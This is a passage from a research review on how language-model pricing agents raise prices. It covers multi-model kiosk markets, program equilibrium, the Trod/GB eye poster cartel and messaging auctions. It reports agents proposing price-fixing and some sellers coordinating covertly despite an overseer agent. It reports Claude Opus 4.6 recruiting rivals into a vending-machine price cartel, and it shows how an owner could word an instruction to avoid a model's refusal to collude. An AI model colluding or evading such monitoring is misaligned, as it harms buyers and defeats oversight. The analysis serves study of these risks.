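| 4 DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 |
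| 4 GPT | $2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | $2.08 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | $2.06 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | $1.55 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | $1.55 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 2 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 5 |

A group of two Gemini and two Claude agents came closer to monopoly profits than any group of four agents running the same model. At least in this market, sellers do not need to use the same model to keep prices high.

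The models differ greatly even when all the agents in a market use the same one. Four GPT agents charged the highest prices and earned less than under competition, because they had priced many customers out of the market. Four Gemini agents did the same in 4 of their 20 runs, when they kept their opening price of $3.00. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each firm was earning less than half what it would have earned under competition.

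The models' remarks about price wars were also a poor guide to their prices. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 percent of their notes and Claude agents in 4 percent, yet four Claude agents charged much more than four DeepSeek agents. Fish and colleagues found that such remarks were linked to higher prices within GPT-4, but that link evidently does not hold across models.

### Who leads on price

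Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50, regardless of their rivals. Prices fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them and the market tended to stay at the price it had reached. Gemini agents changed their price in half of the early periods but only 8 percent of the later ones, while for Claude agents the share fell from 27 to 3 percent. Lee concludes that Gemini acts as an anchor because its prices start highest and settle highest.

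The opening prices could depend on the prompt, in which Lee told the agents to stay between $0 and $5. Claude's $2.50 is the midpoint of that range. Lee used only one prompt, so the results don't show where these markets would have settled with a different range.

Lee estimates the effect of mixing models by comparing each mixed market's profit index with the average for markets where each of those models competed only with itself. Mixing Gemini with DeepSeek raised the index by 0.25, and mixing it with Claude raised it by 0.16. Mixing Claude with DeepSeek lowered it by 0.19, and mixing all four models lowered it by 0.38. The index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

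The evidence for Gemini's role as an anchor is suggestive at best. None of the seven mixing effects is significant in Lee's main test after correction for seven comparisons, although the drop in the four-way market is barely significant in a second test (p = 0.049). Markets with two Gemini and two GPT agents had a profit index of 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the next ten. A single Gemini agent among three other models did not hold prices up. The claim therefore depends mostly on Gemini's markets with Claude and with DeepSeek.

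Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT agents, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. In the runs that did not settle, the GPT agents kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals kept changing theirs in response.

Lee did not force any agent to cut its price, but the ordinary runs suggest that punishment was rare. After period 30, Gemini agents lowered their prices only 22 percent of the time in the period after a rival undercut them, and Claude agents only 18 percent. In this market, a kiosk that drops its price from $2.05 to $1.50 while the other three hold theirs increases its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. If Gemini and Claude agents responded as rarely to such a deep cut, cheating would be profitable. However, Lee counts undercutting by as little as a cent, so the agents may respond more often to a 55-cent cut.

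### Who collects the profit

When two models share a market, the one with the slightly lower price usually earns more. The table shows each model's profit index in the mixed markets and the number of runs, out of 20, in which the first model earned more than, the same as or less than the second.

| First and second model | First model's profit index | Second model's profit index | First earned more / same / less |
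|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0 / 14 / 6 |
| Gemini, DeepSeek | 0.59 | 0.87 | 1 / 5 / 14 |
| Claude, DeepSeek | 0.27 | 0.39 | 3 / 7 / 10 |
| Gemini, GPT | 0.52 | 0.17 | 15 / 1 / 4 |
| Claude, GPT | 0.25 | −0.32 | 18 / 1 / 1 |
| GPT, DeepSeek | −0.48 | 0.26 | 5 / 1 / 14 |

In the Gemini and DeepSeek markets, Gemini agents charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek agents $1.79. With a thousand people on the beach, a Gemini kiosk would earn about $152 a day and a DeepSeek kiosk about $186. The Gemini agents seldom responded when rivals undercut them, so they kept losing customers. In human markets, economists call this pattern price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and its followers sell more by charging slightly less.

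Lee ranks the models by profit, with DeepSeek first, then Claude, Gemini and GPT. This order holds in all six pairings, but the gap between Claude and Gemini is small, and they tied in 14 of 20 runs. When all four models competed, Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek, with a profit index of 0.16 against 0.12, although Lee says the order was the same.

A firm can gain by leading even if the other firms earn more than it does. DeepSeek agents had a profit index of only 0.24 when they competed among themselves. If two of the four owners switched to Gemini, their index would rise to 0.59, though they would earn less than the two who stayed with DeepSeek. All four firms would be better off, at the swimmers' expense.

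Another experiment suggests that mixing models from different companies does not reliably prevent collusion. Lee summarizes the experiment, in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the quantity-setting market from Lin and colleagues. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### What each agent sees

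Two firms can also buy the same model and connect it to their market in different ways. Bichler and colleagues found that agents charged high prices when they were given a full record and set one price every period, and nearly competitive prices when they were given a summary and issued price probabilities. With identical products, buyers kept 15 percent of the total gains from trade under the first setup and 95 percent under the second.

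To find the cause, they varied the set-up of the full-record agent in the standard kiosk market, running each version five times. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, as did replacing the full record with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further, and the index fell to 0.13 when the agent also gave probabilities and updates came only every 50 periods. Results varied widely between runs, so these effects are only rough estimates, but the information the agent sees clearly matters more than the form of its answer.

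The agents' notes fit this explanation. When the agents had full records and could see the rival's prices, they discussed the rival's behavior in 96 to 99 percent of their notes. When they had summaries and could not see the rival's price, they did so in only 3 to 6 percent, and wrote mostly about which of their own prices had earned money. An agent that doesn't consider its rival's behavior has little reason to pass up a profitable price cut.

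### Anchoring high and undercutting now and then

When a full-record agent was paired with a summary agent, Bichler and colleagues found that one agent often maintained a high price while the other profited from it. In these runs, both agents used Gemini 3 Flash, sold identical products, and updated their choices every period.

When both agents could see each other's prices, the full-record agent stayed at the price ceiling for the last 100 periods. The summary agent matched that price two thirds of the time. The rest of the time, it charged one step less and took every customer. The summary agent earned 66 percent of their combined profit, which was 98 percent of what a monopolist would have earned.

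When the summary agent could not see its rival's price, it learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, and it raised its price after the full-record agent did. The full-record agent then repeatedly undercut it, won back customers for a while, and returned to a high price. Bichler and colleagues call this cycle "anchor-and-harvest".

An example shows how an unequal split can still benefit the seller that earns less. Suppose two kiosks sell identical bottles that cost them $1 each. A thousand swimmers a day buy from the cheaper kiosk, and none will pay more than $2. The first kiosk usually charges $2.00 and the second always charges $1.90, so the second earns $900 a day and the first earns nothing. Every fourth day, the first kiosk charges $1.80 and earns $800. It averages $200 a day, which is better than a price war in which both end up selling at cost. The second kiosk averages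 $675 a day, or 77 percent of their combined profit. In the actual run, the summary agent was the cheaper seller about three quarters of the time and earned 71 percent of the combined profit.

Swimmers in this example pay $1.87 or $1.88 on average, though prices never settle and one kiosk keeps undercutting the other. Someone who checked this market on a single day might think it was healthy competition.

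The agent with the fuller record can earn more or less than its rival. Bichler and colleagues had both agents name a single price but gave one of them a summary instead of the full record. With rival prices visible, the summary agent earned 86 percent of the profit. The full-record agent earned 75 percent when it couldn't see its rival's price. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra replaced Gemini and prices were visible, the two agents split the profit equally at the ceiling without reasoning, but the full-record agent took 96 percent with medium reasoning. Each result comes from a single run of 300 periods, so the percentages could easily change in a repeat. Prices well above the competitive level recurred across the runs.

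### Where the results conflict

The results conflict most directly on the effect of the number of sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, four patient agents set prices less than half of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, while Lee's four Claude agents set them 80 percent of the way. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, four full-record agents stayed at the price ceiling, three full-record agents went through repeated price wars and recoveries, and three-seller markets that mixed full-record and summary agents became competitive. Adding a seller evidently does not have the same effect for every model and set-up.

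The results also differ when an agent cannot see its rival's prices. Such an agent brought the market close to competition in one study but learned to follow a high price in another. The experiments differ in too many ways, including the model, the demand, the prompt and the length of the record, to tell which difference is responsible. Running the same pairing in both markets would be an inexpensive first test.

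The evidence on markets that mix models from different companies comes from small or inexpensive models. Lee used the cheapest models with almost no reasoning, and in the mixed markets of Bichler and colleagues, every agent used the same model. None of these papers tested two companies' flagship models in the same market with reasoning switched on.

None of these studies forced a price cut in a market that mixed different companies' models, either. Tran and Yu found only one untrained model, GPT-5.2, that matched price cuts for the sake of later profit, and they tested it only against itself. Against a model that stops adjusting its price early, as Claude Haiku did, GPT-5.2 might never have a price cut to match. A model that keeps changing its price, like GPT-5 nano, could trigger the matching repeatedly and drive both sellers' prices down to the competitive level.

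## Reaching an understanding through public text or readable code

The pricing agents described so far learned about their rivals only from market data, such as prices and sales, but real firms also publish text. A kiosk owner can announce next week's price, write "fair price: $1.90" in an online listing, or promise to match any competitor, and a language model setting prices for the other kiosk can read all of it. She could also publish the program that sets her prices. The other owner can learn more from these than from a price change alone, without receiving a private message.

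### One price among eighty

Two patient kiosks can sustain a high price, but nothing in the market indicates which one. With the usual discount factor of 0.95, the threat of a permanent return to competition can sustain any common price from just above $1.47 to about $2.30, which includes more than 80 prices in whole cents. If one kiosk charges $1.92 while the other charges $1.70, the first earns about $220 a day from a thousand swimmers, slightly less than under open competition.

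Economists call an option a focal point if people expect each other to choose it because it stands out. A public statement can create one. The second owner only has to notice that both owners have seen the $1.90 figure, and doesn't have to agree that it is fair. The statement helps the owners choose a price but not keep to it, because it creates no punishment for a kiosk that later undercuts.

Two copies of one language model may not need a public statement to coordinate, since they learned from the same text and tend to respond to the same prompt in the same way. Lee's Gemini agents all opened at one price and the Claude agents at another, so a published number could matter more between models from different companies than between copies of the same model. Models may also copy a number because it is in their prompt, as most of Tran and Yu's small trained models did with a reference price.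 A rival's announcement might have the same effect if a firm gave it to its pricing agent, though larger models may be less likely to copy the number.

A firm can use its pricing software as a signal if everyone knows how the software behaves. The consultancy Brattle's *Pricing Algorithms and Collusion* (2021) notes that academics and policymakers have long suggested that firms could use pricing algorithms to invite rivals to coordinate. It adds that when firms use such algorithms openly, their conduct starts to look more like an exchange of information between competitors than like independent pricing.

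### A promise to match

Some publicly stated pricing policies help sellers maintain a price as well as choose it. Suppose both kiosks promise to match any lower price, and customers always claim the lower price. Both then sell at the lower of the two listed prices. If one kiosk lists less than $1.92, the other can only change the outcome by listing even less, which reduces its own profit. If one lists more than $1.92, the other earns the most by listing $1.92. Listing $1.92, the monopoly price, is therefore never less profitable than listing any other price, whatever the competitor lists.

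*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits this result to two papers from 1986, one by Kalai and Satterthwaite and one by Salop. In practice, some customers won't bother to claim the lower price, which makes undercutting more attractive again.

### Two prompts and a divided market

Firms also write prompts, which competitors never see. In the Tech Policy Press article *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) tested whether a prompt's tone affects coordination. Two Google Gemini agents chose how much of two products to produce in a market where prices depended on total supply. Both agents saw past prices, quantities and trends, but not each other's profit or strategy. Jain and Kiran ran the market for ten rounds with each of two prompts.

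| | Competitive prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Profit from outperforming the competitor | Profit from efficient decisions |
| Methods | Aggressive tactics | Planning and operational efficiency |
| Focus | Staying ahead and capturing market share | Balancing supply and demand |
| Result | Partial specialization by round 5 | Complete split by round 2 |

With the neutral prompt, each agent took over one product. Jain and Kiran conclude that harmless-sounding business language can speed up collusion, and they want firms to disclose their prompts and test different wordings before using them.

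The evidence is weak. The article reports no repeat runs, so the difference between two rounds and five could be chance. An agent told to capture market share also has a reason to stay in both products, so the prompts differ in more than tone. Jain and Kiran suggest that neutral language makes communication between the agents clearer, but the agents could communicate only through market data.

The article doesn't give the firms' costs, the prices or a competitive benchmark either, so readers can't tell whether the firms split the market by colluding. In the similar market that Lin and colleagues used, a firm with a unit cost of $70 would leave a product to a rival with a cost of $40 even if both were competing, because the rival's monopoly price is only $70.

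In one experiment in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five language-model firms chose production and investment levels in three runs of 300 periods. Over the last 50 periods, investment was almost always at the competitive level, but the leading firms held back production, which kept prices above the competitive level. The paper calculates that if every firm had switched to its best response, the market would have come within 1 percent of the competitive outcome in at most six steps from every observed state.

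The calculation shows that firms able to work out their best response would soon have been competing. The language models may not have been able to work it out, so the paper goes too far in taking this result as further evidence of intentional collusion rather than difficulty in finding the best output.

### Programs that read each other

Publishing code can create a much stronger commitment than publishing a price. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the others before choosing an action. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

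Suppose each kiosk owner submits a program that charges the monopoly price if the other program is the same as itself, and the competitive price otherwise. The table assumes a thousand people on the beach and shows what happens if the first owner keeps this program while the second considers alternatives.

| Second owner's program | First kiosk's price | Second kiosk's price | First kiosk's profit | Second kiosk's profit |
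|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rule | $1.92 | $1.92 | $337 | $337 |
| Always charge $1.66 | $1.47 | $1.66 | $297 | $196 |
| Always charge $1.47 | $1.47 | $1.47 | $223 | $223 |

In the ordinary market, a kiosk that cut its price to $1.66 earned $412 because its rival was still charging $1.92. Here, the first kiosk's program detects the change before anyone buys a bottle and charges $1.47 instead. The second owner can then earn at most $223, so she keeps the original rule. This works even if the market opens for only one day, so it doesn't matter how patient the owners are.

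Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. If one kiosk's program threatened to sell at its cost of $1, the other could earn only about $69 a day. That threat could sustain any common price from about $1.14 to $2.80. Readable code therefore makes choosing a price harder. It also doesn't rule out competition, since two programs that always charge $1.47 are in equilibrium too.

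The shared computer is a strong assumption, because real shops run their software on their own servers, where an owner could publish one program and use another. The threat works only if the rival can verify which program is running and knows that nobody will change it before customers arrive.

### Agreement without identical code

Even with a shared computer, the rule is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with the same rule would fail to cooperate if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. The kiosks would also end up at $1.47 if one program specified $1.92 and the other $1.93. Programs that the owners wrote separately would hardly ever match.

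A more robust rule is to charge the monopoly price if the program can prove, within a fixed length, that the other program will charge it too, and otherwise to charge the competitive price. Two programs that follow this rule can both charge the monopoly price of $1.92, even though each needs a proof about the other. If a short enough proof existed that both would charge $1.92, both would find it and charge that price, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that this reasoning also works for programs with limited search, provided the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this theory whose proofs a computer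 can check.

Programs can also simulate each other to predict what the other will do. To avoid an endless loop, each program cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program. If that probability is 5 percent, two programs need an average of 20 runs to reach an answer. With three sellers at the same probability, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 more, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) warns that the number of simulations can grow without limit.

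Firms would rarely see a competitor's full program. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also modelled programs with only partial information about each other. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain. Cooperation also became more common in a simulated population where the more successful programs spread.

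### Rules that a rival can decode

Firms can also coordinate if one learns the other's pricing rule and then picks its own. *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) models firms that commit to pricing algorithms for a time, can discover each other's algorithms, and can occasionally revise their own.

His slides include a two-day example. Each firm earns 2 a day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper firm earns 3 and the other nothing. Firm 1's rule is to charge the low price on day one and copy firm 2's price the next day. Firm 1 will get to revise this rule overnight with probability μ.

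If firm 2 charges the low price on day one, it earns 1. On day two it earns 1 again if firm 1 keeps its rule, and at most 3 if firm 1 revises it, so it can expect no more than 2 + 2μ in total. If firm 2 charges the high price instead, it earns nothing on day one. But then firm 1, following its rule, charges the high price on day two, and firm 2 can undercut it and earn 3. Even if firm 1 revises the rule, firm 2 can earn 1, so it can expect at least 3 − 2μ in total.

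The high price is better if μ is below one quarter. Firm 2 raises its price only because it knows firm 1's rule and expects that rule to last.

Salcedo concludes that collusion is inevitable if customers arrive often and firms revise their algorithms rarely enough. In every equilibrium, the firms' combined profit will then very probably be close to a monopolist's once each firm has had a chance to revise.

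The condition that firms revise their algorithms rarely enough is very demanding. *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2026) defines an effective discount factor, which measures how much a firm cares about what happens after the next revision. Salcedo's result applies as this factor approaches zero. With an interest rate of 5 percent a year, the factor is 0.5 if a firm revises its algorithm once in 20 years, and 0.1 if it revises once in 180 years. With five revisions a year, the factor is about 0.99, and many outcomes besides monopoly become possible.

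Lamba and Zhuk still expect algorithms to make collusion easier. In their model, each seller responds only to its rival's current algorithm, not to earlier history. In equilibrium, both sellers earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns about the monopoly profit or more. This result still requires firms to know each other's algorithms. A competitor could read a short pricing rule, but a language model's prompt would reveal only part of how the agent behaves.

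### Higher prices without punishment

A pricing rule that a firm commits to can raise prices even if nobody designed it to punish competitors. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) studies firms whose software reacts to competitors' prices.

Suppose the second kiosk installs software that always sets the most profitable price given the first kiosk's price. The first owner knows that if she cuts her price, the other kiosk will immediately cut its own, so she has less to gain from a cut. By the demand formula, her best price is now about $1.64, and the software responds with $1.54. She earns $237 a day and the second kiosk earns $295, both more than the $223 each would earn under ordinary competition. Swimmers pay more, even though the software is only maximizing that day's profit.

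If both firms use such software, even the monopoly price is possible. Brown and MacKay show that firms can sustain it with simple rules that set each firm's price as a linear function of its rival's, without any cooperate-or-punish scheme. They also show that competitive prices cannot arise in equilibrium if any firm's algorithm depends on a rival's price.

Badly chosen pricing rules can raise prices much further. Brown and MacKay describe a seller on Amazon that set its price for a book at 0.9983 times a competitor's price, while the competitor charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book reached nearly $24 million. This was not an equilibrium, since neither seller could expect to sell a book at that price.

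Brown and MacKay estimated the effect on ordinary prices by fitting their model to data on allergy medicines from five large online retailers. In the model, differences in the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent. These figures come from comparing the model with a hypothetical market in which all five set prices simultaneously, so they depend on the model being right.

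A test that counts only punishment as collusion would miss this kind of overcharging. Tran and Yu's test, which uses forced price cuts, would correctly classify the second kiosk's software as an ordinary competitor.

### Language models that write and read strategies

Language models can write programs and read those of others, so researchers can use them to test some of this theory. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time, and still 84.2 percent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

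That accuracy might be enough to deter undercutting. Suppose each kiosk's agent charges $1.92 if it predicts that the other program will cooperate and $1.47 if it doesn't, and each agent misjudges 15 percent of programs, independently of the other agent. Two cooperative kiosks would then average about $310 a day each, while a kiosk that planned to undercut could average at most about $246. However, the test used only a partner that always cooperated. A program that always charges $1.92 and one that retaliates against price cuts would both pass, and a competitor would need to know which one it was facing.

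Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents built on the open model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten successive programs, and each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one, and the finished program could read the opponent's current code. The researchers told agents to maximize their payoff, to do so without deception, or to use deception where it helped, and ran each pairing ten times.

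The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. Once there was a history of play, the agents seem to have found it more useful than the code. But they kept adapting to each other. From the second round on, a language model judge classified only 9.9 percent of their programs as independent of the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat. Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

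Readable strategies don't guarantee cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which reinforcement-learning agents that could see each other's strategies did not learn to cooperate. Language models might do better because they can interpret code without running it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this ability to build a practical form of program equilibrium.

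None of these experiments involved prices, and apparently no published experiment has had language models exchange pricing code. The results may not carry over to pricing. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, and the models' training data probably includes a great deal about tit-for-tat, whereas pricing programs would have to settle on one of many possible prices. Researchers could test this in the kiosk market by letting agents write pricing programs with and without access to each other's code. They could then replace one program with an undercutting version to see whether the other responds to the code itself or only to the lower price.

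## Explicit agreements between agents or the people behind them

A rival who sees a public announcement has to guess whether it was meant as an invitation to collude. In a private message, a seller can propose a price, ask for an answer, and complain later if the other seller breaks the agreement. People have long fixed prices this way, and pricing software can carry out their agreements. Language models can also write the messages themselves, so agents may agree on prices without anyone at either firm having asked them to.

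### Two poster sellers on Amazon

The poster case mentioned at the start involved two British firms, Trod and GB eye, that sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK site. The CMA found in 2016 that they had agreed not to undercut each other there unless a third seller was cheaper. The agreement ran from 2011 to 2015.

Repricing software normally does the opposite. It looks up the competing offers for a product and lists slightly below the cheapest, down to a minimum the seller chooses. Suppose two sellers run such programs on a £10 poster, each with a minimum of £5 and a step of one penny. After 500 cuts, both reach £5. If one or the other cuts its price every 15 minutes, this takes about five days.

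To avoid undercutting each other, two sellers only have to add an exception to their pricing programs, so that each program matches or ignores the other seller's offer. Trod and GB eye set up their software to carry out their agreement. The agreement didn't apply when a third seller was cheaper, so it could keep prices up only on products where the two firms had no cheaper competitor.

GB eye reported the cartel and escaped a fine under the CMA's leniency policy for the first member to confess. Trod admitted its part and received a fine of £163,371. The firms had also discussed the arrangement by e-mail. The CMA therefore did not need to infer collusion from price patterns or test how one program would have responded to a price cut by the other.

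### Giving the order in plain words

The owner of a poster shop could tell a language model, "We have an understanding with GB eye, so don't undercut them." Ordinary repricing software accepts any setting, but a language model might refuse this instruction.

The owner can easily avoid a refusal by not telling the model about the agreement with the competitor. The instruction "Match GB eye and undercut everyone else" would carry out the cartel just as well, and a firm acting alone could have the same policy. The model couldn't tell from the instruction that the firms had an agreement, because it never saw their conversation.

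There is little direct evidence on how often models refuse to collude. GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not, but they had only asked it about collusion, not instructed it to collude. In the experiments on certification requirements described earlier, an explicit instruction to collude made collusion more profitable, so refusals evidently did not prevent it. Tran and Yu told two models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, to follow a trigger strategy in their asset-trading market, holding back until another trader deviated and then retaliating. Both models responded to forced deviations as instructed. Such a strategy can enforce a cartel, but the instruction to follow it need not mention one.

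None of these experiments measured how often a model refuses when its user admits to having fixed prices with a competitor, and apparently nobody has published such a test. There is more evidence on what models do when another agent proposes fixing prices.

### Five sellers with a message channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared markets with and without messages between sellers. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. If a bid was at least equal to the asking price it was matched with, the two agents traded at the midpoint between them.

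Agrawal and colleagues prompted sellers to secure the maximum profit for their company by the last round, balancing high margins against making sales. In one version, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, with no suggestion in the prompt of what to write. The researchers ran ten sessions with messages and ten without, and later added two kinds of outside pressure.

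| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, out of 150 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages, with pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column is total profit divided by the average margin. It is a rough estimate because the prices are averaged over rounds rather than lots.

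Sellers who could send messages asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and a language model that scored their private reasoning found more signs of coordination. But they earned less, because they sold only about half as many lots. The buyers' estimated total gain also fell, from about $980 to $410. The differences in price and profit are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap for both.

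Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price and anything above it as supracompetitive. That benchmark is arbitrary, because the five sellers and five buyers, who each want to trade one lot, can all trade at any price between $80 and $100. The $90 price only divides the gain equally. The comparison between markets with and without messages is better evidence than how far prices are from $90.

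Sellers' results also depend on the buyers. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 sellers with a message channel faced a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet buyers. They sold at $91.44 on average and earned $603, about as much as the sellers without messages in the first experiment. Claude sellers asked for less and averaged $88.63. A group with three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers earned the most, $638, but this lead could easily be due to chance.

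The largest price increase came from a message signed by the company's CEO, which said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades and would decommission any seller that failed to maintain healthy margins. This gave sellers a goal besides profit, and each could meet it by refusing to sell cheaply, whether or not the others did the same. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may have held out for higher prices without colluding.

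The overseer was another agent that read the sellers' messages. The sellers' prompt included a warning that they could lose their licence for colluding. If the overseer gave their messages its worst rating, they were limited to five characters per message. Average prices fell, although some sellers tried to keep coordinating covertly. When the sellers also received the CEO's message, oversight made almost no difference to the price.

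### Thirteen models and a generous judge

Agrawal and colleagues do not report how many sessions produced an agreement. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to counting them. It describes an auction with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The prompt told each agent that its only goal was to maximize its cumulative profit and that another system handled risk checks. Agents could send private messages to any participant that accepted them, or stay silent.

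OpenAI's o3 then read the records and rated them for illegality on a scale up to 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 75 percent for Grok 4 to 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39 percent and Claude Opus 4 at 36 percent. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached 71 percent and its V3 model 26 percent, which suggests that more reasoning may lead to more collusion. The two Grok models show a similar gap, but they differ in more than reasoning.

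Some of the messages were plainly attempts to fix prices. An o4-mini seller wrote, "Plan: each of us asks $102 this round to lift clearing price." Other sellers proposed taking turns at the best trade.

However, the judge also gave scores of 9 or 10 to sellers who had only agreed on a price with a buyer. In one game, DeepSeek R1 suggested that a buyer bid $50 while it asked for $14, so that they would trade at $32 and undercut the other sellers. This may subvert a sealed auction, but a seller who offers a customer a better deal than its rivals do is not really forming a cartel. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often sellers conspired against buyers.

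The post also doesn't compare its results with a market without messages. It shows that many models will propose fixing prices when profit is their only stated goal, but not that buyers paid more as a result. The prompt may also have made the agents less cautious about the law by telling them that risk checks were someone else's job.

### A conversation that lowered prices

Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, provide that comparison for two firms that set prices. Both researchers work at CADE, Brazil's competition authority. Each unit costs a firm $2, and its sales depend on the two prices:

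own sales = 1,400 − 200 × own price + 100 × rival's price

Each firm earns $3,200 per round at the competitive price of $6 and $3,600 at the monopoly price of $8. Neves and Bussmann used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with English and Portuguese prompts, and Sabiá-3, a model from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, with Portuguese prompts. Both agents in each market ran on the same model, saw the last 20 rounds, and were told to maximize profit. The prompt for the runs below also encouraged them to explore prices actively.

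In the version with messages, the agents talked to each other before setting their prices. The prompt encouraged them to discuss anything that might increase their profit, a stronger nudge than the one in the auction by Agrawal and colleagues.

| Model and language | Median prices, no messages | Median prices, messages | Average profit, no messages | Average profit, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
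| Gemini, English | $7.30 and $7.30 | $6.79 and $6.82 | $3,371 | $3,085 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | $8.30 and $8.30 | $4.95 and $5.44 | $3,557 | $2,729 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | $7.01 and $8.90 | $7.02 and $7.21 | $3,311 | $3,099 |

In all three comparisons, the agents that talked earned less than those that didn't, and less than ordinary competitors would have. Two pairs had lower median prices when they talked. In the third pair, one firm's price stayed the same while the other's fell.

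Neves and Bussmann nevertheless conclude that supracompetitive prices emerged in every scenario and that Portuguese Gemini agents did better than English ones when they could talk. Their own figures contradict both claims. The low prices are unlikely to be a misprint, because at $4.95 and $5.44 the demand formula puts the first firm's sales at 954 units, very close to the reported median of 951.

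In round 17 of the English run, the agents agreed that an increase of 5 to 10 cents was reasonable for the next round, and that either could raise its price by up to 15 cents if it explained why afterwards. If they had raised their prices by 5 cents every round from the competitive level, they would have reached the monopoly price within 40 rounds. They were still talking in round 369, but the median price for the whole run was only about $6.80, so they can't have followed this plan for long. They also kept bringing up collusion. In round 119, one firm called a coordinated approach interesting, then ruled out explicit collusion in the next sentence.

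These results come from single runs that Neves and Bussmann chose as representative, so they don't prove that conversation lowers prices. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that sellers who communicated settled on significantly higher prices. Still, the Brazilian runs show that two agents can discuss raising prices for hundreds of rounds without making collusion profitable.

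### Price cartels among vending machines

The best-known agreements between agents come from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can e-mail each other. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, into a price cartel. According to the website Claude World, they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. The price of water rose to $3, and Futurism quotes Claude Opus 4.6 as writing, "My pricing coordination worked!"

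The model's instructions told it to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance. The Arena prompt for the later Claude Mythos Preview also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to the web page *Andon Labs*. A shop owner would probably not write either into a prompt, so the simulation is better evidence of what models will do under pressure than of how often ordinary pricing agents form cartels.

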